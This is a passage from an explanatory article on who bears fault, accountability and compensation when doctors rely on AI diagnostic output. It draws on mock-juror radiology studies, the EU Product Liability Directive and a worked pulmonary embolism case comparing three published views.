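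In the 2026 mock-juror experiment that Penn State described, jurors also blamed a radiologist less for missing a bleed if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after the AI, rather than only once. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient had a suspected stroke and, because of the missed bleed, received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. This severe harm may have influenced the jurors, but both versions of the case included it, so it can't explain the difference in blame.

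In both radiology studies, the radiologist missed an abnormality. The AI had flagged it in the 2026 study, while the 2025 study also included versions in which the AI missed it. Neither study involved written reasoning, so neither provides direct evidence about a doctor who follows a persuasive but false step. Mock jurors also read only a short account, hear no opposing experts and, in many such experiments, do not discuss the case. Real claims often settle before a jury hears them. The findings are therefore better evidence of how blame might shift than of how often doctors would lose in court.

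They do support the worry behind the thyroid example. If a doctor expects more blame for overruling a correct AI than for following a wrong one, agreeing is safer for the doctor. With a very accurate model, that could reduce mistakes overall. But it undermines the reason for having a doctor review the output, because the doctor can only catch the AI's errors by disagreeing with it.

Developers may also have to pay compensation under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, but must still show that the product was defective. One error in the reasoning of a model that is usually right may not be enough to show this.

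### Who was at fault in the embolism case

The table shows how each of the three views assigns fault when the patient collapses at home. The second row and the entries on payment are inferences from the arguments, because none of the three views includes a full compensation scheme.

| | Who should have checked | Who answers for the decision | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB | The doctor | The doctor, to the licensing board | The policy holds the doctor accountable for harm, but boards don't set damages |
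| Toro-Tobon and colleagues | The developer and hospital first, because the doctor can't be the only safeguard | All three, according to their part in the failure | More of the cost falls on the developer and hospital |
| Parsons and Rodman | The doctor, at least for the choice to send her home | The doctor | Left open |

The facts partly support the FSMB's view. The doctor suspected a clot, could have looked up the rule, and had no good reason for skipping the scan. Better software could have prompted the doctor for an estimate but couldn't have supplied it.

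Toro-Tobon and colleagues would have a stronger case if the details were slightly different. Suppose the developer had written a display stating that the model had assessed the patient's clinical probability, and the hospital had warned no one even though its own audit had found that this statement was often false. The doctor should still have noticed the conflict with their own suspicion, but most of the fault would lie with the developer and the hospital, which could have fixed the problem for every patient.

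The division proposed by Parsons and Rodman is hard to apply here because the treatment decision depended on the diagnosis. Choosing whether to scan means weighing the chance of a clot against the harms of the test. By the earlier calculation, a high-scoring patient with a normal D-dimer might still have about an 8 percent chance of embolism. A doctor who knew that figure could decide with the patient whether to accept the risk, and then answer for the choice, but one who had read only that embolism was "excluded" accepted it for her unknowingly. The diagnostic output has to include its uncertainty for the doctor to own the decision in the sense Parsons and Rodman intend.

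The 8 percent figure also shows how much the duties to check, answer and pay can differ. If doctors sent twelve such patients home relying on the model's sentence, about one would have a clot. A malpractice claim could follow in that case, but the other eleven patients would have suffered no harm to claim for. Under the FSMB's policy, the doctor's reasoning may have been equally deficient in all twelve cases, since a good outcome does not replace a rationale. A licensing board would be unlikely to hear about the eleven, who would have no reason to complain. The hospital could find all twelve by searching its records for high-risk patients who went home after a normal D-dimer without a scan.
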